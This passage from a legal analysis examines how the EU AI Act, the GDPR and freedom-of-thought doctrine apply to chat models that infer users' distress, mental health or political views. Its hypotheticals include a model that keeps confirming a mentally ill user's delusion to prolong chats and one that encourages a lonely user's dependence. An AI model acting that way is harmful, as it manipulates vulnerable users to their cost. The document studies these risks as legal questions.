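On these criteria, a crisis line shown to A would almost certainly remain a matter of privacy. The strongest case for absolute protection is against a police programme that searches the chats of people who have kept their politics to themselves and infers their opinions from indirect signs, because it combines sensitive content, little control and a grave context. Most of what chat companies do falls between these two cases, and the criteria include no rule for weighing one factor against another. Ligthart has also suggested a different way to keep the right workable.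 *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) argues that some elements of the right should have a few implied limits, as long as these leave its essence intact. If a court accepted that, A could lose even after showing that the inferred despair is a thought.

Context is the least stable of the criteria. Ligthart and colleagues contrast requiring a person to reveal emotions and intentions to get a gun licence, which many would accept, with requiring it in a criminal prosecution, which most legal systems forbid. An inference kept in a company's files can be used in more than one setting. If a chat model showed a helpline number to A in March because of what it inferred, the same inference could be used in a custody hearing in October. A judge who had considered only the first use would have called the intrusion mild.

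## What the EU AI Act's emotion recognition rules cover, and why text falls outside them

A judge applying the proposed criteria for freedom of thought would consider how serious an inference was and what someone might do with it. The AI Act's emotion recognition rules depend first on what data the system used. They cover a system that infers despair from User A's voice, but not one that infers it from A's sentence about Friday, even if the second system is less accurate and more people see its results.

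### The definition

The law firm Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* divides the definition in Article 3(39) into three elements. The system's purpose must be to identify or infer something, its target must be a person's emotions or intentions, and it must do so from that person's biometric data.

The purpose of a system is the use its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A classifier built to find distress clearly meets the purpose element of the definition. A general chat model that merely softens its tone is a harder case, because its provider could say it built the model to answer questions. The definition covers both identifying emotions, where a system matches a face or voice against an emotion that someone has programmed into it, and inferring them, where it works out the emotion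 by other means, such as machine learning.

*Recital 18*, part of the Act's preamble, lists examples of emotions and intentions, from happiness and anger to shame and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, so counting smiles is not emotion recognition unless the system infers from them that someone is happy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "emotions" broadly and add that a company cannot avoid the rules by calling anger an "attitude".

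A's despair is an emotion, and a plan to die is an intention. B's approval of the manifesto is neither, though predicting that B will act on it might count as inferring an intention. C's case is the most doubtful, because the European Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, yet lists detecting depression among the technology's uses. A system that looked for psychosis in C's face might therefore fall outside the rules even though it used biometric data.

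The third element, biometric data, excludes most chat. The Act's definition, in Article 3(34), is broader than the GDPR's, which covers only data that can identify someone uniquely. One could argue that it includes text because it mentions "behavioural" characteristics and writing is a behaviour. But the European Commission explains behavioural biometrics in terms of movements, gestures and motor skills, with examples such as gait, voice, eye movements and keystrokes. On that account, biometric data can include how a user types but not the words themselves.

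Some signals in a chat window are close to the boundary between biometric data and text. If the service recorded how long A paused between letters, or how fast A deleted a sentence, it would be analysing keystrokes. If it kept the deleted sentence and read it, it would be analysing text, although A might find that more intrusive. The time A sends a message reveals something about A's habits but nothing about A's motor skills, so the time alone is probably not biometric data.

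Voice chat is harder to classify. A service that transcribes a user's speech and gives the chat model only the words seems to be analysing text from then on. A model that processes the sound directly can also detect a tremor or a long silence, and the provider may be unable to show whether the words, the tremor or the silence made the reply gentler.

### A ban, a high-risk listing and a duty to inform

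Three rules apply to systems that recognise emotions from biometric data.

| Rule | Where it applies | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 5(1)(f): ban on inferring emotions | Workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Annex III, point 1(c): high-risk duties | Everywhere else, and at work or in education where an exception applies | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
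| Art. 50(3): duty to inform | Wherever the system is lawful, with an exception for law enforcement | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The second date is new because the EU postponed the Annex III duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, by 16 months in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms the new date, and COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties kept their original date. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also added two bans to Article 5, neither of which concerns emotions. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, they cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material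 or intimate images of people without their consent, and they apply from 2 December 2026.

A companion app that infers loneliness from users' voices must therefore already tell them it does so. But its provider does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. These include managing risks, keeping records, providing for human oversight and achieving appropriate accuracy.

#### The ban

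The ban covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants, including in virtual workplaces. In the European Commission's example of a call centre, the company may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The company may also use emotion recognition to train an employee if the results do not reach human resources and cannot affect the employee's job.

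The term "education" is similarly broad and includes private institutions, online courses and admissions. Anyone may use an emotion-recognising language app at home, but a school may not require its students to use it. If B's university put a chat model into its courses, the ban would apply if the model inferred students' moods from their voices, but not if it inferred them from essays.

#### The high-risk listing

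The Act generally allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give two examples very close to what chat companies do. One is a call centre system that detects anger in customers' voices to route them to a human agent. The other is a smartwatch that uses heart rate and voice to tell its wearer that they seem sad, and suggests ways to feel better. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result.

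A chat company that routes A to another model because of what A typed does much the same thing as the call centre, but this rule does not apply to the chat company. A classifier that passes its conclusion about A to human reviewers shares more than the watch does.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list from the high-risk duties, for example if they only prepare material for a human decision. The exemption does not cover a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them. Assessing an individual's mood will usually count as profiling.

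#### The duty to inform

Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is being used on them. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, the notice must be clear, reach children as well as adults, and appear no later than their first exposure to the system. For example, a video game might show a message before play begins, telling players that it records their faces to capture their emotions. The rule also applies when the deployer analyses a recording later.

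The notice does not have to explain why the company wants to know people's emotions, although data protection law may require that explanation. Giving notice does not make an unlawful system lawful. The police may use emotion recognition without telling people if the rules governing their powers permit its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime and appropriate safeguards are in place. The other transparency duties in Article 50 apply to police unless a law explicitly authorises secrecy.

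### What the Commission has said about text

The European Commission approved its guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025 and, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), formally enacted them that July. Paragraphs 239 to 270 of the February text deal with emotions. Under paragraph 251, a system that infers emotions from written text, by analysing content or sentiment, to define "the style or the tone of a certain article" falls outside the ban because it does not use biometric data, but a system that infers emotions from the way someone types is banned.

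The first example concerns an article's tone, which can differ from the writer's feelings. A journalist can write a mournful obituary while feeling cheerful, so software that labels the obituary mournful has not inferred the journalist's emotions. It would therefore fall outside the ban even if text were biometric data. A company could not rely on this example alone to show that it may infer a worker's despair from messages.

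The reason behind the example applies to any text, so it is more useful to that company than the example itself. Paragraph 265 also states generally that systems that infer emotions or sentiments without biometric data are out of scope. In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission repeated the article example, referred to "typed text" and added stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. That addition weakens the argument that a person's writing style is a behavioural characteristic, though the example again concerned only the article's tone.

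One of two other passages in the draft that bear on chat describes a content moderation tool that scans text and pictures and may sort them in ways that reveal political opinions. The European Commission says this is not biometric categorisation, since the tool does not use biometric data. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, draws the same conclusion about scanning for extreme political opinions, which is close to what a classifier would do with B's messages. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by political opinion from biometric data and, unlike the emotion recognition ban, is not limited to work and school. A company therefore may not infer B's politics from a photograph, but neither this ban nor the high-risk listing for biometric categorisation stops it from inferring them from three weeks of B's questions.

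In the other passage, on AI companions, the European Commission writes that the Act does not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk, but that one could become high-risk if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from voice or video calls. A companion that works only by text would not become high-risk on that basis.

#### A gap in the wording of the ban

The Commission's position on text is weaker for the ban than for the other two rules. The high-risk listing and the duty to inform both refer to emotion recognition, which Article 3(39) defines by reference to biometric data. The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), does not use that defined term or mention biometric data. It covers AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education. The next ban in the list, on categorising people by race or politics, does mention biometric data. A worker's lawyer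 could argue that the legislators would have mentioned it in Article 5(1)(f) too if they had meant to limit that ban to biometric data.

The European Commission acknowledges the difference in wording but limits the ban to biometric data for consistency with the other rules on emotion recognition. Recital 44, which explains the ban, gives this reading some support because it describes the danger of systems that use biometric data. A literal reading would also have the strange result that inferring emotions from text would be forbidden at work but would not even require a notice elsewhere. The Commission's reading is therefore probably right, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

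The wording also causes disagreement about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban mentions only emotions, whereas the definition in Article 3(39) includes intentions, so inferring intentions at work seems to be allowed. The Commission uses the definition both to limit the ban to inferences from biometric data and to extend it to intentions. If a court read the ban literally on both points, it would prohibit an employer from inferring from messages that a worker was miserable, but not from inferring from the worker's voice that they intended to resign.

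### One employer, three ways to detect burnout

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant that answers questions about work and gives managers an estimate of each person's risk of burnout. The assistant could base these estimates on what people type, how they type or how they sound.

| What the assistant analyses | The ban | High-risk listing for emotion recognition | Duty to inform under Art. 50(3) |
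|---|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | Does not apply, on the Commission's reading | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Typing rhythm | Applies | Irrelevant, since the system is illegal | Irrelevant, since a notice cannot cure the breach |
| Voice | Applies | Irrelevant, since the system is illegal | Irrelevant, since a notice cannot cure the breach |

If an employee writes, "I can't face another week of this," the emotion rules do not prohibit the assistant from using those words to report a high risk of burnout. If the assistant instead based the report on the employee typing more slowly since January, the employer would be breaking the law, even though slow typing is much weaker evidence. A system that combined the two would also be illegal, because the ban applies even when only some of the data is biometric.

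The assistant that reads messages might still be high-risk for another reason. Annex III separately lists AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If the managers used the burnout scores to decide who gets a demanding project, the system would probably fall under that listing, which covers text as well as biometric data. The duties for listed systems also start in December 2027, and they would regulate the assistant but not ban it.

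#### Why a wellbeing programme is not an exception

The ban has an exception for medical reasons, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly, limiting therapeutic use to medical devices that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress does not qualify, nor does assessing motivation or job satisfaction. The employer could not rely on the exception by arguing that it wants to prevent burnout, because under the Commission's guidelines a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education remains prohibited. The exception does allow, for instance, a tool that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions.

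The European Commission expressly treats burnout detection as prohibited, so it must regard burnout as more than tiredness. The employer could also argue that burnout is a form of exhaustion, and that fatigue is a physical state outside the Act's definition. The Act does allow a system that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep. The Commission also says that identifying sickness is not emotion recognition. It does not reconcile this with its position on burnout, and a court might have to.

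The safety exception is a little more promising. It covers the protection of life and health but not property, so an employer may not use it to catch thieves. The European Commission accepts that a company could measure stress where a loss of concentration would be specifically dangerous, such as around hazardous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer must show an explicit need, look for a less intrusive method, limit the monitoring in time and scale, and use the data for nothing else. An office that monitored every employee's calls for signs of suicide risk would be trying to protect life, but it would have difficulty meeting these conditions because the monitoring would cover everyone indefinitely. A brief measure for one person, backed by an expert's written opinion, would have a better chance.

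Under the AI Act, an employer can monitor every employee's wellbeing through typed messages without qualifying for the medical or safety exceptions, though other laws may still prohibit it.

### Whether the reasons for the ban apply to text

The European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives the legislators' reasons for the ban. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. They described the systems as unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise, and warned of discrimination and intrusion. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* also lists the imbalance of power at work and in education as a reason. The Commission's guidelines list freedom of thought among the rights at risk, alongside privacy and dignity,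 so the ban partly protects the right that A, B and C might invoke.

The scientific concern applies partly to text. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argued in comments to the Dutch data protection authority that people often show emotions they do not feel, for example by looking calm to avoid a quarrel. Writers do this too. An employee who ends every email with "Happy to help!" may be furious, and a novelist can describe a character's despair without feeling it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* adds that scholars disagree about what an emotion is, which is a problem for every type of data, including text.

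But text, unlike a facial expression, can state an emotion. "I have been depressed since March" is better evidence of depression than a frown, and a system that accepts the statement needs no theory linking muscle movements to feelings. The criticism in Recital 44 has more force the further the system goes beyond what the person wrote. Several states of mind could have produced A's sentence about Friday, just as several could produce a scowl. Companies have not published the accuracy of their own distress classifiers, so there is no good evidence that inference from such sentences is reliable enough to escape that criticism.

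Inferring emotions from text also risks discrimination. A text classifier may misjudge a dialect much as a voice system may misjudge an unfamiliar accent. The two systems' errors will affect different people, and nobody has shown that the errors from text are smaller.

Analysing text is less intrusive than analysing voice in some ways and more intrusive in others. People can reread and delete a message before they send it, but few can steady a shaking voice, which favours treating text more leniently. But a voice may show only that an employee is upset, while the employee's messages may explain that the cause is a miscarriage or a dying parent. The imbalance of power is the same for text and voice, because an employee can no more refuse the company's chat assistant than its headset, and a manager who sees a burnout score has the same power over the employee whichever source it came from.

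### Closing the gap or leaving it

The legislators' reasons therefore apply to much of the text analysis that their rules leave out. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticises the Act for reversing the precautionary principle, because the EU expressed serious doubts about the science and then banned the technology only in narrowly defined cases. Caso is criticising the limits on where the ban applies, but one could also criticise the limits on which data it covers.

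A practical argument for closing the gap is that employers could easily exploit it. A call centre barred from analysing emotion in its employees' voices could transcribe their calls, delete the recordings and look for anger in the transcripts. Its managers would receive much the same report. The employer could argue that a transcript records only what people said, not how they sounded. If a court accepted this, other employers could avoid the ban in the same way.

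The EU's directive on platform work could serve as a model for a rule that applies regardless of the type of data. It covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps, and bars the platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A delivery company will then be unable to run a burnout classifier on its couriers' messages, but a bank can still run one on its clerks' messages without breaching the AI Act's emotion recognition ban. Clerks seem to need this protection as much as couriers do.

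The best argument for leaving text outside the rules is that emotion is part of what words mean. Software that sorts complaints by urgency, suggests a politer email or summarises a tense meeting has to detect anger. A person who writes to a chat model about a death in the family expects it to recognise their grief. If the ban covered text, an employer might have to give staff a model that ignored their distress, or hope that the safety exception applied when one of them mentioned suicide. A duty to inform users would also do little, since almost every chat service would show the same notice and users would soon stop reading it.

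Limiting the rules to biometric data also makes it fairly clear when they apply, because companies know whether they are processing a voice. It is much harder to determine whether a model has inferred an emotion from a sentence or simply understood the sentence, especially when the only evidence is a gentler reply. Companies need to be able to tell what Article 5 bans, because violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

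These objections are persuasive against extending all three rules to every chat, but much weaker against a narrow ban on systems that infer the emotions of identifiable workers or students from text and report them to an employer or school. Under such a ban, the assistant could still respond kindly to a worker who writes "I can't face another week of this", but it could not tell the manager how the worker feels. The ban would still need an exception for emergencies, and its drafters could start from the wording of the platform work directive.

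The EU could extend the ban to text by amending Article 5, which it has to keep under review. It reopened the article in 2026 but did not add text. Article 2(11) already lets member states adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and collective agreements can do the same, but no similar provision covers students.

### The bans that do reach text

Two other bans in Article 5 apply regardless of what data a system uses or where it is used, including in A's home. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

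Each ban also applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under Article 5(1)(a), distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission treats lawful persuasion as out of scope, along with manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

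Because an effect is enough, a company cannot rebut the claim that it distorted a user's behaviour just by saying it never meant to. But the technique must still be one that Article 5(1)(a) forbids, and the harm must be significant. A suicide attempt or the loss of someone's savings would clearly qualify, while annoyance or an extra hour spent chatting normally would not.

These conditions may not cover the earlier example of a model that grows warmer when it infers that A is lonely. The company conceals its commercial purpose, so the technique may well be manipulative. But there is probably no significant harm if A merely chats for longer, though there may be if A gives up friends and treatment because the model has encouraged dependence. Article 5(1)(b) fits less well, because its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness or a bad week. A's lawyer would have to show that A was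 vulnerable because of age, a disability such as lasting depression, or a situation such as poverty.

C has a stronger case if the belief in coded messages comes from a lasting mental illness. Suppose the model keeps confirming the belief because agreement prolongs the chat, and C eventually stops taking medication and comes to serious harm. C could point to a disability, a distortion of behaviour and significant harm. The company would reply that its model answered C as it answers everyone and exploited nothing. A record that its classifier had already flagged C would damage that defence, because the company would have known about the vulnerability. If C is a novelist, there is no vulnerability and most likely no harm.

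The harm threshold is also the main difference between the AI Act's two bans and freedom of thought. Harm is only one of Shaheed's four factors, so a claim about manipulated thought might succeed without it. The two bans do not prohibit manipulation that changes C's beliefs but leads to no harmful act.

Two more bans may apply to text in some cases. Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, could apply if a company rated B's character from months of chats and a landlord used the rating to refuse B a flat, because the rating would have led to worse treatment in an unrelated context. Article 5(1)(d) restricts predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality, so it could limit police use of B's messages for that purpose.

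These four bans cover what someone does to a person or predicts about a person's conduct, so none of them prohibits merely inferring that a person is unhappy. An employer that runs a burnout classifier over its staff's messages and stores the scores has not yet distorted anybody's behaviour or treated anybody worse, so the AI Act lets it keep the scores. An employee who wants them corrected or deleted has to use the GDPR.

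## How data protection law treats inferences about health and belief

The GDPR covers both those burnout scores and User A's sentence about Friday because they are personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether it comes from a face, a voice or typed text. Companies outside the EU must also comply when they offer services to people inside it.

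Conclusions about a person also count as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that his answers were personal data, and so were the examiner's comments, because the definition includes opinions and assessments. A classifier's score for a person is an assessment in the same sense.

A chat company needs a legal basis under Article 6 to process any personal data. It can often rely on its legitimate interests, unless the user's interests or rights outweigh them. Preventing suicide is a strong legitimate interest. Processing special category data is harder to justify, because the company must also satisfy one of the ten exceptions in Article 9.

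### Sensitive facts revealed indirectly

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data concerning health, which includes mental health. The prohibition also covers ethnic origin, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, sex life and sexual orientation. Emotions are not on the list, so if a model infers that a user is irritable, the inference is personal data but probably not special category data.

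The CJEU has held in three judgments that Article 9 of the GDPR covers inferred facts. This matters because users often don't state facts about their health or beliefs directly.

*Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name. The state's ethics commission published the declarations online. The head of an environmental body refused to file one. The CJEU reasoned that readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name. It therefore held that publishing the name was processing of special category data, even though Article 9 does not list names.

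*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) arose after the German competition authority restricted Facebook from combining users' accounts with data about their visits to other websites, which could include those of political parties and health services. The CJEU held that Facebook was processing special category data if the visits revealed sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if Facebook was not trying to learn it.

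The judgment most relevant to chat models is *Case C‑21/23* (2024), known as *Lindenapotheke* after a German pharmacy. The pharmacy's operator sold non-prescription medicines through an online marketplace, and a competitor sued because he had not obtained customers' consent to process health data (Taylor Wessing, 2024). The data included customers' names, delivery addresses and the products they ordered. Customers might have been buying for a child or a neighbour, but the CJEU classed the orders as health data even if the medicines were for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability and not with absolute certainty" (quoted in HÄRTING, *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*).

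If an order for hay fever tablets is health data, labels marking A's account as a possible suicide risk and C as possibly losing touch with reality must be too. The label "approves of extremist ideology" would reveal a supposed political opinion of B's, while "threatened a named person" describes B's conduct and need not reveal any opinion.

These judgments may extend to the messages themselves, since a reader could deduce A's state from the text before any classifier runs. The CJEU added in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set. On a literal reading, a chat service would need an Article 9 exception whenever someone asked about a rash. Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* objects that this reading could turn explicit consent into a "tick-box exercise". A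 court might limit the rule by distinguishing between storing text from which someone could infer depression and running a system built to infer it. That would help ordinary chat services but not operators of distress classifiers.

### Whether a wrong inference counts

The CJEU said in the Meta case that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A's flag is therefore health data even if A is only moving house, and C's flag is health data even if C is writing a thriller. Shaheed also considered accuracy irrelevant when people are punished for inferred thoughts, but the CJEU's interpretation binds every judge in the EU.

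A company might argue that an unreliable flag reveals nothing. Only 12% of the users flagged for suicide risk in the earlier illustration were at risk, whereas most people who order medicine online probably take it themselves. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* notes that the CJEU required a certain degree of probability, and the court did not specify a number. But the flag still raises the estimated chance that A is at risk about eightyfold, and the company acts on the flag. The argument would also weaken the company's case under Article 6, which requires processing to be necessary for its purpose, because a flag that reveals nothing about suicide risk can hardly be necessary for preventing suicide.

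### Which exceptions a chat service could use

| Exception in Article 9(2) | Routine scanning of all chats | An emergency involving one user |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Possible, if users can refuse and keep the service | Possible, if the user agreed in advance or agrees when asked |
| Vital interests | No | Only if the user cannot consent |
| Data manifestly made public | No | No, for a private chat |
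| Substantial public interest | Only under an EU or national law | Only under an EU or national law |

#### Explicit consent

Accepting general terms of service is not explicit consent. The company would have to ask A specifically whether it may look for signs of a mental health crisis, and A would have to be able to say no. In the Meta case, the CJEU held that users who refuse a particular use of their data must be able to keep using the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Some of the people most at risk would presumably refuse consent. Consent works better for an optional feature such as ChatGPT's trusted contact, because A chooses the sister as the contact and agrees to the alert beforehand.

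Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so if a user describes their sister's depression, the user's consent does not cover her. Bird & Bird raises the same problem about customers who buy medicine for someone else. A company that relies on consent needs a parent's agreement for children below an age that each member state sets between 13 and 16.

#### Vital interests

This exception applies only if the person whose data the company processes is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, which limits its use in suicide prevention. A is typing coherently and could answer a question, so A is physically able to consent, and suicidal thoughts do not by themselves make an adult legally incapable. If A writes about having swallowed pills and then stops replying, the company has a good case for using the exception to alert an ambulance service.

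The exception also covers threats to another person's life, but with the same condition. B is able to consent and would presumably refuse, so the company could not rely on the exception to report B's political opinions, even if a victim were in real danger. It would need a different exception, or a report that revealed no special category data.

Routine scanning does not qualify because the company has to process everyone's messages before it can know who is incapable of consenting. In the Meta case, the CJEU rejected a similar argument under the parallel rule in Article 6. It held that a commercial social network could not justify processing its users' data by citing the protection of life in a purely abstract and preventive way. Facebook seems to have seen this problem early, since it left out the EU in 2017 when it expanded software that scanned posts for signs of suicidal intent.

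#### Information the user has made public

A private chat does not become public just because a company receives it. Information counts as public only if the user clearly intended to make it available to everyone. Publishing one conversation also does not allow the company to use the rest. The opinion of a CJEU adviser in *Schrems v Meta* (2024) describes a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion. An Austrian court asked whether Meta could therefore use other data about his orientation for advertising, and the CJEU later ruled that it could not. Similarly, if B posts a chat about the manifesto online, that does not allow the company to search B's other chats for political opinions.

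#### Substantial public interest

Preventing suicide and terrorism is in the public interest, but a company can use the public interest exception only if it has a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and provide specific safeguards. Laws that require companies to detect distress might qualify. A related exception for health care requires that a professional bound by secrecy be responsible for the processing, so it would suit a hospital's chatbot better than a general-purpose one.

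Without such a law, explicit consent is the only exception that a chat company could realistically rely on for routine scanning.

### When a flag becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get the score explained, because the lender would be unable to explain it and the agency would not have to.

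Suppose a university buys a classifier from a company and suspends students who score above a threshold. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the seller's scoring of a student would be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if a university official signed the suspension letter.

When one company both scores and bans users, the legal analysis depends on how much its reviewers contribute to the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, because the company had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation, so their involvement appears to be more than symbolic. But reviewers who have too many cases may start approving whatever the system flags.

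In 2018 guidance, EU data protection authorities said that whether an effect is significant depends on whether the decision considerably affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something or discriminates against them. Offering a crisis line has no such effect. Routing A to a slower model for one answer almost certainly doesn't either, but it could if the second model refused A ordinary help for months.

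An age restriction is harder to judge. An adult misclassified as 15 loses some features. If a quick check restores them, the effect is small, but an adult without an identity document may lose them permanently. A ban is the most likely to count as a significant effect, especially if B needs the service for work or study. The Dutch ruling on Uber concerned drivers who had lost their source of income, so it helps B less if B used the model only for conversation.

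If Article 22 applies, the decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human review, state their view and contest the result. Where the decision relies on special category data, Article 22(4) allows it only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. If an automatic ban based on B's inferred opinions had a significant effect, it would be unlawful without such consent or such a law.

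A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person properly consider each case. B then gets a fairer decision, but a stranger also reads three weeks of B's chats.

### Seeing and correcting an inference

A company must tell users why it processes their data, on what legal basis, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. Users can also ask for a copy of their data under Article 15. This covers a stored suicide-risk score and, in principle, ChatGPT's safety summaries if OpenAI can link them to the user. The right to a copy is limited to protect other people's rights, and national law may let a company withhold information that would endanger a police investigation into B.

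Users are also entitled to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the competing interests. If B were banned automatically and the ban had significant effects, B could use this ruling to find out which kinds of messages had raised the score.

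Correcting an inference is harder than seeing it. In *Nowak*, the CJEU said that an exam candidate cannot use the right of correction to replace wrong answers, because the answers accurately record what he knew at the time. A company could similarly argue that a score of 0.8 accurately records what its classifier produced in March. The authorities' 2018 guidance supports A, since it applies the right of correction to profiles and scores as well as to the data behind them. A could also argue that the label "suicide risk" is a claim about A and is false. Article 16 lets people add their own statement to an incomplete record, so A should at least be able to have the company add a note about the house move.

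These rights are of little use if the inference exists only in the model's activations. When a model softens its reply because of A's earlier words, it processes personal data, but the activations normally disappear once it has answered. The company can give A the transcript, which contains the gentler reply but not the reason for it. It could rerun the conversation with a probe to produce a distress score, but that would create a new inference about A, and the right of access covers data the company already holds.

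Users can inspect the inferences a company records about them, but almost nothing of those that remain inside the model. Unrecorded inferences usually do less damage, since nobody can send them to an employer. But if one makes the model treat a user as fragile in every conversation, the user's only practical remedy is to tell the model it is mistaken.

### What regulators have decided

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has been among the most active against chatbots. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Luka promoted Replika as a virtual friend that could improve users' emotional wellbeing. The Garante found that the company had not properly identified a legal basis for processing users' data, gave users an inadequate privacy notice and lacked effective age checks. In January 2025 the Garante had ordered the companies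 behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after they replied that European law did not apply to them.

Neither decision settled whether a company may infer distress from chats. The Garante did not need Article 9 to fine Luka, because the company had failed to meet more basic requirements. A regulator examining a distress classifier would probably start with the same requirements, asking what the company had told users and which legal basis it had chosen for inferring distress.

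### The proposed amendments

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act is now law, but the part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. A leaked early draft, which the privacy group noyb compared with the current law in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), would have limited most of Article 9 to data that *directly* reveals a sensitive fact about a specific person. This would have undone the three CJEU judgments and removed much of the protection against inference. The European Commission dropped the change from the version it published (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*).

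The Commission instead proposed a new exception for processing in "the development and operation" of an AI system, in wording reproduced by CED (2026), which represents European dentists. The company would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data. A company can hardly claim to avoid health data while running a distress classifier, which is designed to find it, even if running one might seem to count as "operation".

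The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, narrowed the exception further. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a May 2026 draft excluded data collected through prompts. A June draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), limited the exception to "incidental and residual" data and excluded data that people provide to an AI system in use. Under the June draft, the exception would not cover A's message, which A provided to a system in use, or A's risk score, which is not incidental because the classifier's purpose is to produce it.

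The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), that position allows special category data in training material only if it remains there unintentionally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

The same position would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. noyb's press release *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and argues that AI companies' interests would generally prevail over users' rights. That seems overstated, because companies would still have to weigh their interests against users' and respect the right to object, according to KIberblick. The change also concerns Article 6, so a company that flagged A for suicide risk would still need an exception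 under Article 9.

Article 22 seems likely to remain largely unchanged. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomes the Council's removal of a proposal to weaken it. A draft report from two European Parliament committees would also largely preserve the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

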